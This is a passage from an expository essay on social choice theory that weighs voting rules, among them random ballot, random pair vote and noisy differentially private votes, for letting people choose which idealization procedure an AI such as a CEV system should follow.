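People can also agree on a procedure because they make conflicting predictions about it. Suppose Ann wants outcome x and Ben wants outcome y, and each values their own outcome at 1 and the other's at 0. Procedure P would lead to either x or y. Ann is 90% sure it would lead to x, and Ben is 90% sure it would lead to y. Procedure Q would lead to a compromise that both value at 0.7. Both rank P above Q, because each expects a value of 0.9 from P and only 0.7 from Q.

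At least one of them must be wrong. If P leads to x with probability p, then P is worth p to Ann and 1 − p to Ben. These values add up to 1, so P is worth 0.5 or less to at least one of them, while Q is worth 0.7 to each.

Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each must think he has at least a five-in-six chance of winning.

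The same thing can happen when people choose a voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a group that has to vote on an amendment. The amendment's supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them, so everyone is happy to require a two-thirds majority.

Mongin argues that an observer who wants to respect people's preferences needs reasons for preferring P to Q, and must take those reasons from the people themselves. Ann's and Ben's reasons contradict each other, so their agreement gives the observer no reason to prefer P to Q, or Q to P. Similarly, Gilboa and his co-authors argue only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel should be stopped.

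Different predictions don't always make an agreement spurious. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes that unanimity should count if some single belief would lead everyone to the same preference. In one of its examples, an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of success and an investor thinks it has a 30% chance. Both want the investor to provide the money in return for half the profit, and both would still want this if they agreed on either figure. Ann and Ben's agreement fails the test, because p and 1 − p can't both be above 0.7. The test needs only people's utilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler consider this a practical advantage, because beliefs are hard to observe and asking for them may invite manipulation.

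A defender of the vote could reply that the designers have no right to overrule two people who agree. Mongin leaves room for this reply by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a decision is legitimate because the people made it. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not a fatal one. On this view, the designers may adopt P because Ann and Ben voted for it, but they can't also claim that P is better for both.

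### Whether random dictatorship still follows

Gibbard's step from mixtures to random dictatorship relies on ex post Pareto, which forbids choosing Q when everyone ranks P above it. If that agreement may be spurious, the condition is less convincing. Without it, the designers could use other strategyproof rules, such as the random pair vote.

If there is also a third procedure, R, that Ann and Ben both rank last and value at 0, the random pair vote selects P with probability 2/3 and Q with probability 1/3. If P is really equally likely to lead to x or y, this lottery is worth about 0.57 to each of them, compared with 0.5 for P. But if Ann and Ben both want x, and P really would lead to it with probability 0.9, the random pair vote still selects Q one time in three, which reduces the value to each of them from 0.9 to about 0.83. The gain in the first case equals the loss in the second, so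 the designers would benefit from the random pair vote only if they expected spurious agreement to be more common than genuine agreement.

They might prefer to respect genuine agreement and override only spurious agreement. A decision scheme can't do this, because it uses only rankings, and Ann and Ben submit the same rankings in both cases. Any unanimous ranking could come from people who make identical predictions, so a scheme that always respects genuine agreement must respect every unanimous ranking. If it is also strategyproof, it is a random dictatorship.

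Asking for values and predictions separately would let the designers tell the two cases apart, but it would not change the result. Suppose a strategyproof rule chooses among S, G and F by lottery and has to respect a unanimous first choice only when everyone makes the same predictions. If everyone agrees on what each procedure would produce, and the three outcomes differ, participants can still assign any utilities to the procedures and agreement on a favourite is genuine. By Hylland's theorem, the rule must therefore be a random dictatorship on those ballots. As before, participants can replace their predictions and values, one person at a time, with others that leave their utility for each procedure unchanged. If a replacement changed the lottery, somebody would gain by submitting the other predictions and values, so the rule remains a random dictatorship even when predictions conflict.

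Spurious unanimity therefore weakens the case for ex post Pareto. But to avoid random dictatorship by dropping ex post Pareto, designers have to be willing to sometimes override genuine agreement too.

### Pooling predictions and values

If the designers stopped insisting on honest ballots, they could average people's predictions and values and work out the best procedure themselves. Ann's and Ben's average prediction is that P leads to x with probability 0.5, which makes P worth 0.5 to each of them, so the designers would adopt Q even though both prefer P. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, considered groups that form shared beliefs from members' beliefs and shared values from members' values. If the method respects unanimous beliefs and guarantees Pareto optimality,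 it must take its beliefs from one person. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that respecting unanimity without ignoring some people remains difficult even if society can use individuals' beliefs more flexibly.

Gilboa and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the Pareto condition only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that a society satisfies this condition exactly when its beliefs are a weighted sum of individuals' beliefs and its utilities are a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even this restricted condition can contradict what everyone would prefer if they pooled their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool that information.

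Rules that use predictions and still reward honesty can have spurious agreement built into them. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, show that when people vote on plans for different states of the world, a strategyproof and unanimous rule must choose somebody's favourite outcome in each state. For instance, Ann might choose the outcome if solitude makes people gentler and Ben the outcome if it makes them harsher, with the two swapping states whenever each thinks the other's is more likely. Both can safely be honest, but the swap is a bet they accept only because their predictions conflict. Participants might also fail to see that honesty is safe. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, require honesty to be obviously best, meaning roughly that its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result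 of lying. Only a fixed dictatorship meets this requirement among unanimous rules of this kind.

### Choosing before anyone knows the outputs

The designers could instead try to keep everyone equally ignorant. Arbital's article on CEV notes that as long as nobody knows the outputs, Alice has little basis for persuading Carol that the AI should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued similarly in 1962 that people find it easier to agree on constitutional rules when they can't tell how later decisions under those rules will affect them.

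Whether ignorance helps participants depends on what a forecast would reveal. Suppose Ann values x at 1 and y at 0, Ben values them the other way round, and both value Q at 0.7. If they think P is equally likely to lead to x or y, each values P at 0.5, so they agree on Q. If an accurate forecast then reveals that P leads to x, Ann will name P and Ben will name Q. The random ballot is equally likely to pick either, so its expected value is 0.85 for Ann and 0.35 for Ben. Before the forecast, each was equally likely to end up with the higher figure, so the expected value of a consultation with a forecast was 0.6 for each of them, less than the 0.7 they would get without one.

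Now suppose P is equally likely to give both of them what they want or to be a disaster for both. Without a forecast, they choose Q again. A forecast lets them choose P if it is good and Q otherwise, which is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.85.

| What the forecast reveals | Value to each without it | Value to each with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether P suits Ann or Ben | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Whether P suits both or neither | 0.7 | 0.85 |

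This suggests publishing what affects everyone alike and withholding who would win, but a real forecast would usually contain both kinds of information. People can also still guess who would win. In the original example, Ann and Ben got into trouble because each had a confident guess.

Uninformed people can also choose something that all of them regret. Nakada and colleagues consider people who pick a voting rule before they know what they will vote on, and who want to be on the winning side as often as possible. Suppose nine of them adopt a two-thirds rule, under which a proposal needs six votes. If every later proposal has exactly five supporters, a different five each time, all the proposals fail and the average person gets their way only four times in nine. Everyone could do better under a rule that reversed every decision. Nakada and colleagues show that a rule that doesn't use chance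 can avoid this for all possible later preferences only if it is a weighted majority rule, which gives each person's vote a fixed weight and may break ties in any way.

The regret could be much worse with idealization, because the AI might act on a faulty procedure before anyone noticed. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV and look at its output before letting it act. They are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in combat, and are tempted to override it. If they refuse to look, an error in their work may turn the world into paperclips. Arbital's suggested compromise is that one person looks at the output and can tell the programmers only "proceed" or "stop".

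Designers of a consultation could apply this check to each procedure before offering it. Participants would then know that none of the procedures had looked disastrous to the checker, but not who would win under each one. An ancient Greek checker, however, might reject every good procedure because its outcome lacked heroic deaths. Arbital also points out that if a project needs a dozen attempts to pass, the attempt that passes is probably just the first one whose remaining flaws nobody can see.

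### Publishing evidence instead of a verdict

If the designers announce which procedure they expect to work, they can make a majority vote less accurate. In the earlier example, 101 people all want peace, and each has a clue that is right 60% of the time. Suppose the designers' forecast is right 70% of the time. Anyone whose single clue contradicts the forecast should trust the forecast, so everyone who votes for what they think best will vote the same way. The random ballot then picks the right procedure 70% of the time instead of 60%, but a majority vote falls from 98% to 70%. Designers who want a particular procedure to win could also slant the forecast.

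If the designers published the 101 clues instead, everyone could count them and name the procedure with more support. Every ballot, including the one drawn, would then be right 98% of the time. When people have the same aims, sharing the evidence beforehand keeps a random ballot from wasting the clues of everyone who isn't drawn. When their aims differ, they may have a reason to lie about their clues.

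We can sometimes infer people's evidence from their conclusions. Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will assume the other drew a black one, and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. Once the two people hear each other's answers, they will realize this too. Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases people might need to hear each other's revised opinions many times.

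Such an exchange could also help Ann and Ben. If each gave the other's forecast as much weight as their own, both would conclude that P leads to x with probability 0.5, and both would honestly rank Q first. But they might not treat each other's opinions as evidence. Publishing a range of plausible forecasts might not help, because spurious unanimity can arise even between people who accept the same set of plausible beliefs, according to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025). If Ann and Ben both accepted that the chance of P leading to x was between 10% and 90%, each could still rely on the end of the range that suited them.

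### Who has a reason to forecast well

The designers could pay for accurate forecasts. Suppose Ann reports a probability q that the feud will end within ten years under S, and they pay her 1 − (q − r)², where r is 1 if it ends and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.9, her expected payment is 0.91 if she reports 0.9 and 0.9 if she reports 1. Reporting what she believes gives her the highest expected payment, but the designers can calculate the payment only if somebody eventually observes the result. Observers can check whether a feud has ended, but not whether the AI has found what Ann would really value after a thousand years of thought.

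The designers also can't see what would have happened under the procedures that lost. If they use the forecasts to choose a procedure, a forecaster who predicts disaster under G may prevent G from being used, so the forecast is never tested. The random ballot partly solves this problem. In the five-person example it selects G with probability 0.2, so the designers could pay five times the usual amount for forecasts about G if the draw selects it, and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is then the same as if they always observed the result. A forecaster who cares much more about the outcome than the payment may still publish a false forecast to influence other people's ballots.

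Without payments, participants have little selfish reason to study the menu. Among 8 billion people, each has about a 1 in 8 billion chance of being picked by the random ballot. Suppose studying costs a participant the equivalent of $10 and raises their chance of naming the right procedure from 0.6 to 0.9. Studying is then worthwhile only if the right procedure is worth at least about $270 billion to them. For someone who cares equally about everybody, it is worthwhile if the right procedure is worth more than about $33 to the average person, because all 8 billion people would benefit.

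The designers could strengthen the selfish reason to study by holding part of the draw early. If they first selected 1,000 people at random and later drew one ballot from among them, everybody would start with the same chance of being drawn as before. Each of the 1,000 would find $10 of study worthwhile if the right procedure were worth about $33,000 to them. The designers could even select a single person and give them a year to study, but that person would be an obvious target for lobbying. And if study made them right 90% of the time, they would still be right less often than a majority vote among 101 people who shared an aim, voted honestly and had not studied.

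## Choosing among the rules that reward honest ballots

Designers who insist on honest ballots can still choose between several rules. In the five-person example, the rules give participants these expected utilities:

| Rule | Participants 1 and 2 | Participants 3 and 4 | Participant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Procedure picked by lot, ballots ignored | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
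| Coin flip between random ballot and random pair vote | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Random pair vote | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| G for certain | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last row is a benchmark, since the designers could guarantee G only by deciding on it before they saw any ballots.

G does badly under the random ballot because only first choices count. One participant in five ranks it first, so its chance of winning is 0.2, and that would be the same if the other four ranked it last. All five would be better off if the designers ignored the ballots and picked a procedure by lot, which would give G a one-in-three chance. This is true only if G is a good compromise, which can't be determined from rankings alone. If participants 1 to 4 valued G at less than 0.5, they would prefer the random ballot.

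The random pair vote takes account of the majorities that prefer G to S and G to F. Participants 3 and 4 lose a little under it, because their favourite, F, can never win. The rule's main defect is that it can choose a procedure everyone ranks below another, and this problem gets worse as the menu gets longer.

### What happens with ten procedures

Call a procedure the majority winner if it beats every other procedure in a two-way majority vote, as G does here. A menu of m procedures contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The majority winner is in m − 1 of them and wins them all, so the random pair vote selects it with probability

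(m − 1) / (m(m − 1)/2) = 2/m.

That is 0.67 with three procedures but only 0.2 with ten. If all participants submit the same ranking of ten procedures, their favourite wins 9 of the 45 pairs, which gives it a 20% chance of being chosen. Their second choice wins 8 pairs and has a nearly 18% chance, although everyone prefers the favourite.

Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least three participants, no strategyproof scheme can guarantee the majority winner more than a 2/m chance of being chosen. The random pair vote is the only strategyproof scheme that guarantees 2/m while treating all participants alike and all procedures alike.

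Their proof first averages a scheme over every way of relabelling the participants and the procedures, which keeps it strategyproof and doesn't weaken its guarantee. A 1979 theorem by the economist Salvador Barberà then splits the averaged scheme into two parts. In one part, a procedure's probability depends on how many people prefer it to each rival, and this part never gives a procedure a probability above 2/m. In the other part, the probability depends only on where the ballots rank the procedure.

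A scheme that uses only the places each procedure gets on the ballots can't guarantee the majority winner a probability above 1/2, which is less than the 2/3 that the random pair vote guarantees. For example, if two people rank the procedures S, G, F and a third ranks them G, F, S, then S is the majority winner. If one of the first two switched to F, G, S, the majority winner would be G, although G would still have one first place and two second places. The scheme must therefore give G the same probability in both cases. So in the original case, G and S must each have at least the probability guaranteed to a majority winner, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

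### How close to a lottery over individuals

A procedure is dominated if everyone ranks it below some other procedure. Under Brandt and colleagues' bound, a low limit on the probability of choosing any dominated procedure requires a large share of random dictatorship, but the bound weakens as the menu grows. With ten procedures, a limit of 1% requires at least 90% random dictatorship, and a limit of 5% requires at least 50%. A limit of 10% requires none, but a rule that ignores the ballots can also meet that limit.

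Limits on the probability of each dominated procedure can be misleading when the menu is long, because many small chances add up. Brandt and colleagues therefore also bound the total probability of all dominated procedures. With at least four procedures, if a strategyproof scheme treats participants alike and procedures alike and contains no random dictatorship, this total is at least one half for some set of ballots. With three, the random pair vote keeps it down to one third. If a scheme is a share γ random dictatorship, that share gives dominated procedures no probability, but the remainder can give them at least (1 − γ)/2. Designers who will accept a total risk of at most 10% therefore need at least 80% random dictatorship, however long the menu is.

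The table compares five rules for five participants and a menu of ten procedures. The first two numeric columns give the worst case over all possible ballots.

| Rule | Lowest chance for a majority winner | Highest chance for a dominated procedure | Share of random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Procedure picked by lot | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Randomized Borda | 0.12 | 0.18 | 2% |
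| Random pair vote | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Coin flip | 0.10 | 0.09 | 50% |

Randomized Borda gives each procedure a probability in proportion to its Borda points. The organizers can run it by drawing two procedures and one ballot at random, then adopting whichever of the two that ballot ranks higher. One person's ballot therefore always decides. The rule still counts as only 2% random dictatorship because that percentage measures how much of a scheme consists of adopting somebody's first choice. Designers who object to any single person deciding may prefer the random pair vote, where a majority chooses between two randomly drawn procedures.

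Suppose there are m procedures, with m at least four, and at least five participants. A strategyproof scheme that guarantees the majority winner a probability of α must then sometimes give a dominated procedure a probability of at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) × α. With ten procedures, that is eight ninths of α. Among schemes that treat participants alike and procedures alike, only mixtures of the random ballot and the random pair vote do no worse than this. So designers who care about these two measures need only choose how much weight to give each rule.

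With three procedures, there is a good case for putting much of the weight on the random pair vote, because it gives a majority winner a two-thirds chance. With ten, it can give four-fifths of the probability to other procedures even when everyone has the same favourite. Designers who have to offer ten would do better with the random ballot if they expect broad agreement on a favourite. If they expect a split, shortening the list might help more, although that gives power to whoever shortens it.

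### How well these rules imitate ordinary voting

Many voting rules score each option and select the one with the highest score. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asks how much of that score a strategyproof rule can achieve on average.

For plurality, the score is the number of first choices. Imagine twelve people and nine procedures, with four people naming the same procedure and the others each naming a different one. The random ballot selects the leader with probability 1/3, so the average score of the selected procedure is

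1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2,

half the leader's score. This is the worst case with nine procedures, and longer menus are worse. The fraction that the random ballot can guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, and Procaccia proves that no strategyproof rule can do better than that order of magnitude.

Strategyproof rules can achieve a larger fraction of the highest Borda and Copeland scores, slightly more than half of each, but picking a procedure at random already achieves half. A procedure's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by majority. Its maximin score is its support in its worst two-way contest, and even the best strategyproof rule can guarantee only a fraction of order 1/m of the highest maximin score. This score may depend on one particular contest, and a randomly chosen pair of procedures is unlikely to be the pair in that contest.

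Procaccia concedes that these results are hard to read as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. He still prefers the random pair vote to a blind lot, because it never selects a procedure that loses to every other. This could be an advantage in a consultation on idealization, since a majority would have preferred any of the alternatives to such a procedure.

### How much total welfare the random ballot can lose

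Scores count places and majorities, but the designers may care more about how well off people end up. Researchers measure the loss in total utility by a rule's distortion, which *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) defines as the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility any option could provide to the total the rule provides. This measure assumes that different people's utilities can be added together. Rankings alone give very little information about total utility, so researchers also restrict the utilities, for instance by requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1.

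The best rules that reward honest ballots may do almost as well as any other rule that uses only rankings. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) notes that point-voting schemes, which draw a ballot and then a place on it using fixed probabilities, include rules with almost the best possible distortion. All of these schemes are strategyproof as long as a higher place is never less likely to be drawn than a lower one.

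Another common restriction places people and options in a space, and treats a person's distance from an option as the cost of that option to them. Distortion is then the rule's expected total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost. The random ballot's distortion with n people is 3 − 2/n. To see where this comes from, put S and F at a distance of 2 from each other, four people exactly at S, and a fifth person halfway between S and F who happens to name F. S costs the group 1 in total, and F costs 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. The random ballot's expected cost is

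0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6,

which is 3 − 2/5.

According to *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019), no strategyproof rule can guarantee a distortion below 3 for groups of every size, even if it uses chance. By this measure, the random ballot is about as good as a strategyproof rule can be. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) reports that, when rules need not be strategyproof, the best one known has a distortion of 2.1248 and none can go below 2.1126. Rules that don't use chance can't go below 3. The first rule to get clearly below 3, in 2024, reached 2.753. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) explains that this rule combines a lottery based on majority comparisons with the choice of a random voter's favourite from a restricted set of options.

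These figures make the random ballot look safer than it is for idealization procedures. If we treat one minus a participant's utility for a procedure as their distance from it, participants 1 and 3 are both 0.2 from G, and participant 3 is at F. Participant 1 could then be at most 0.4 from F, by way of G and participant 3. But participant 1 values F at 0, which puts them at a distance of 1, so no space can contain these five people and three procedures at the right distances.

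The guarantee also fails in this example. G's total cost is 0.8, while the random ballot's expected cost is 2.36, which is nearly three times as much and exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 2.6 times. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who all value a compromise at 0.99, the random ballot's cost is about 100 times that of the compromise. The random ballot does worst when opponents who detest each other's favourites nearly all love the same compromise, and the distance model excludes these cases. People who judge procedures by their predictions can easily have such preferences.

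### Replacing one draw with many decisions

The random ballot seems harshest when a single draw settles everything. An AI that makes thousands of separate decisions could instead follow different people on different occasions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz and colleagues, describes when this gives people the same expected welfare as a single draw.

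In their model, the AI repeatedly chooses between two options that differ in certain features. Two patients who need a kidney might differ in how long they have waited and how many years of life they would gain. Each person gives every feature a weight, and values an option by adding up its features multiplied by those weights. If θ is the list of a person's weights, α is the difference in features between the two options, and p is the probability that the AI chooses the first option, then the person's welfare is

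the average over all decisions of (p − ½) × (θ · α).

Everything the AI does can be summed up in one list of numbers, its impact, which is the average of (p − ½) × α. To get a person's welfare, multiply their weight on each feature by the impact on that feature, then add up the results. If the AI tossed a coin every time, everyone's welfare would be zero.

Because welfare is a sum over decisions, the designers can let people vote on each decision separately, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues. Voting by issues is strategyproof if supporting an option never makes the AI less likely to choose it, because an honest vote is then best on every decision and the decisions don't affect each other. The designers can even use majority voting.

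Majority voting on each issue can be better for everyone than drawing one person at random to decide everything. Suppose there are three equally important yes-or-no decisions. Ann wants yes, yes, no; Ben wants yes, no, yes; and Carol wants no, yes, yes. The majority says yes to all three, so each person gets their way on two. If the designers instead draw one person to decide everything, each person gets their way on all three with probability 1/3 and on only one otherwise, for an average of 5/3.

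Designers could try voting by issues on the features of idealization procedures, asking whether people should reflect with others or alone, and whether they should reflect for a long or short time. But these features probably interact. Someone might value long reflection at 1 with others and 0 alone, and short reflection at 0.6 with others and 0.5 alone. Their best vote on length then depends on how they expect the other vote to go, so voting by issues is no longer strategyproof.

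#### When an average can stand in for a draw

If the AI draws a new person for each decision, its expected impact is the same as if it drew one person for all of them. The single averaged model described earlier can match that impact, or come arbitrarily close, by choosing between options with suitable probabilities. It can only come close when, for instance, everybody's ideal is the same and the AI would have to choose with certainty.

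With a separate draw for each of 1,000 equally important decisions, a group with a 0.4 chance of being drawn each time would decide about 400, give or take 15 or so, whereas with a single draw for all of them it would decide all 1,000 or none.

Choosing one idealization procedure and acting on it irreversibly is a single draw. An AI can't apply an average of S and F to all of humanity unless the designers add that average to the menu as another procedure. They could let the AI use S for some questions and F for others, but this works only if earlier answers don't restrict later ones. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be able to rewrite itself, so the first procedure it used might determine whether it ever used the others. If preferences aren't linear, averaging can also bring back the incentive to exaggerate, as it did for Ann and Ben on the scale from 0 to 10.

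#### What the data show

Even with linear preferences, a random dictatorship can be very bad for total welfare. If 99 people would each gain 1 from a decision and one person would lose 200, a random dictatorship approves it 99% of the time, although it makes the group worse off by 101 in total. Majority voting would always approve it. A random dictatorship can fall arbitrarily far short of the best achievable total because a few people's strong preferences can conflict with many people's weak ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss is small if everyone's weights are close to the average.

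To see how often such conflicts occur, they estimated people's weights from recorded choices in four areas:

- **Kidneys:** respondents each made about 400 choices between pairs of patients described by five features.
- **Food donations:** 19 people involved with a food-rescue charity each made 45 choices about who should receive a donation.
- **Trolley problems:** people chose which of two groups to save, and the researchers used those who had answered between 100 and 500 times.
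- **AI responses:** 2,387 people chose between answers written by large language models.

In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option but disagreed about how much it mattered. In the other two areas, they often disagreed about both. The random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable total welfare in all four areas, and it lost less where the average majority was larger. When the AI's choices were close to certain, the random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly across the four areas than the other methods Wojtowicz and colleagues compared. In the AI-response data, some people still did worse than they would have if the AI had tossed a coin, both under the random dictatorship and under the rule that maximized total welfare.

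The designers could guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, though this would lower the average. But that method relies on people's own reports of how strongly they feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

These results are encouraging for AI systems that make many small decisions. They are less informative about the choice of an idealization procedure, where people may hold strong and opposed views about a single outcome. They also don't show whether people would report honestly, because the researchers calculated what each rule would do with the estimated weights, and nobody had anything to gain by misreporting.

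### Whether people see that honesty pays

A strategyproof rule produces honest ballots only if people realize that lying can't help. If participant 5 is used to plurality elections, they might name S under the random ballot to avoid wasting a vote on G. This would reduce their expected utility from 0.4 to 0.3, and that of participants 3 and 4 from 0.56 to 0.4. G would also get no ballots, as happened with strategic voting under plurality.

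Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, tested whether some strategyproof rules are easier to understand than others. His experiment at Ohio State University had 144 participants, in groups of four. In one part, each group divided up four cash prizes, each worth up to $1.25, whose values everyone could see. In some groups, players submitted ranked lists, and a computer went through the players in order of priority, giving each the remaining prize they had ranked highest. In other groups, players took turns picking a prize, also in order of priority. Honesty is the best strategy in both versions and leads to the same result.

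| Version | Games with the wrong result, ten rounds | Games with the wrong result, one round with higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked lists | 36% | 40% |
| Taking turns | 7% | 8% |

In the ten-round version, 29% of the lists contained a mistake. The most common mistake was putting the second-best prize first and the best prize second. Groups with ranked lists made fewer mistakes in later rounds, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The one-round version had 404 other participants and prizes of up to $15. A third of those who submitted lists got them wrong, losing $2.30 each on average.

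Li's explanation is that taking turns makes honesty obviously best, because even its worst result is at least as good as the best result of lying. A player choosing from the remaining prizes only has to take the most valuable one, while a player writing a list has to work out what would happen for each set of prizes that might be left.

The usual random ballot fails this test. If participant 5 honestly names G, someone else's ballot may be drawn and select F, while if they name S, someone else's ballot may select G. The rule passes if the designers first draw a person and then ask only that person to choose. Pycia and Troyan's *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* makes the same distinction for random priority, in which people choose in a random order. That rule is obviously strategyproof if people choose in turn after the draw, but not if they submit rankings beforehand.

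Drawing first, though, would make the person drawn a target for lobbying and show the designers only one person's opinion. They could instead keep the ballots and ask each person, "If we draw your ballot, which procedure should the AI use?" This doesn't satisfy Li's definition, but it removes the need to think about other people's votes.

The random pair vote is harder to repair. Even after the designers draw S and F, someone who votes for S may see F win, and someone who votes for F may see S win. So majority voting isn't obviously strategyproof even between two options. This may reflect the strictness of the definition more than how voters think, since few people would expect to help S by voting for F. It may be harder to get people to submit a full ranking without trying to guess which pair will be drawn. The designers could avoid this by drawing the pair publicly before anyone votes.

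Li's error rates may not carry over to a consultation. His players competed for prizes, so asking for the second-best one could look safer, whereas under the random ballot nobody can take a procedure away from anyone else. He also gave no advice on how to play, while designers of a consultation could tell people that honesty is best. But people who don't understand a rule may have good reason to doubt such assurances. Li notes that Google's advertising materials appeared to imply that one of its auctions was strategyproof when it was not.

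Li also proves that the obviously strategyproof rules are exactly those that an organizer can run using only promises that each participant can check for themselves. If the designers draw a person first, that person can see whether the AI uses the procedure they chose. Under the random pair vote, participants can't check the result without seeing other people's ballots or trusting whoever counts them.

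## Accepting rules that can be manipulated a little

Under a strategyproof rule, no one can gain even slightly by lying. But someone who stands to gain only a millionth of what is at stake may not bother to work out which lie would help, or may prefer to be honest. Designers willing to rely on this can use rules that Gibbard's theorem excludes.

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, call a rule ε-strategyproof if no participant can gain more than ε in expected utility by misreporting. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so if ε is 0.001, a person can gain at most 0.1% of the distance between the best and worst possible results.

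This allowance doesn't help rules that don't use chance. If a lie changes the result from y to x, and the liar prefers x, they might value x at almost 1 and y at almost 0, and so gain almost the full range of possible value. The designers therefore need a rule that uses chance, so that each ballot shifts only a little probability.

### A large vote with a little noise

One such rule comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics so that no single person's data can change the probability of any result by more than a small factor. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar devised a method of this kind called the exponential mechanism. Applied to a vote, it can choose each procedure with probability proportional to

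exp(ε × s / 2),

where s is the number of first-choice votes for that procedure.

Suppose a million people vote, ε is 0.001, and S gets 450,000 votes, F 350,000 and G 200,000. S leads F by 100,000 votes, so its weight is exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, times F's. S is almost certain to win, whereas under the random ballot it would win only 45% of the time.

When one participant moves their vote from one procedure to another, one weight rises by a factor of exp(ε/2) and another falls by the same factor. The total weight can't fall by more than that factor. So no procedure's probability can rise by a factor of more than exp(ε), which is about 1.001. The participant's expected utility can't rise by a larger factor either. Since expected utility is never above 1, no one can gain more than about 0.001 by lying.

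The actual gain is usually much smaller. With 200,000 copies of each person in the five-person example, S and F get 400,000 votes each and G gets 200,000. If one copy of participant 5 lies and names S instead of G, the probability of S rises from 0.5 to 0.500125, and that person gains about 0.00006. Under plurality, the same lie would break the tie and that person would gain 0.25.

The price is that the leader can lose a close race. The table assumes that the third procedure is far behind.

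| Leader's margin in votes | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 73% |
| 5,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |
| 20,000 | 99.995% |

The rule is therefore of little use for small consultations. If 1,000 people choose between two procedures and one leads by 200 votes, the leading procedure wins only 52.5% of the time.

Counting first choices also leaves G with practically no chance in the enlarged example, although everyone would prefer it to a coin toss between S and F. The designers can instead let s be the number of people who prefer a procedure to whichever rival does best against it. G's score is 600,000, and S and F each score 400,000. One ballot can change any of these scores by at most 1, so nobody can gain more than about 0.001 by lying. G's weight is now exp(100) times that of either rival, so G is almost certain to win. G's win is worth 0.8 to copies of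 the first four participants and 1 to copies of participant 5, compared with 0.56 and 0.4 under the random ballot.

### How closely a noisy rule can follow an ordinary one

Birrell and Pass show that designers can do something similar for any voting rule that doesn't use chance. Their method gives the ordinary winner a weight of 1. Every other procedure loses a little weight for each ballot that would have to change for it to win, until its weight reaches zero. With k procedures, the result is always one that the ordinary rule would have selected if at most

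k(k + 1 + ε)/ε − 1

people had voted differently. For three procedures and an ε of 0.001, this is about 12,000 people, however many vote. That is 1.2% of a million voters, but only 0.012% of 100 million, and Birrell and Pass argue that ordinary counting errors could be as large. Under plurality, a changed ballot can narrow a lead by two votes, so a lead of more than about 24,000 is completely safe.

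They also give a version based on the exponential mechanism, which usually stays closer to the ordinary winner but has a small chance of a larger error. With 100 million voters, three options and an ε of 0.005, the chance that the result is more than 5,000 ballots away is at most 0.00001.

No method of this kind can reliably pick the winner when the vote is very close. Suppose one ballot decides whether S or F should win. If the rule gave the rightful winner a 90% chance whichever way that ballot was cast, the ballot would move at least 80% of the probability. Birrell and Pass prove that with three options and an ε of 0.05, no such rule can pick the ordinary rule's winner with at least 70% probability on every set of ballots, unless the ordinary rule is a dictatorship.

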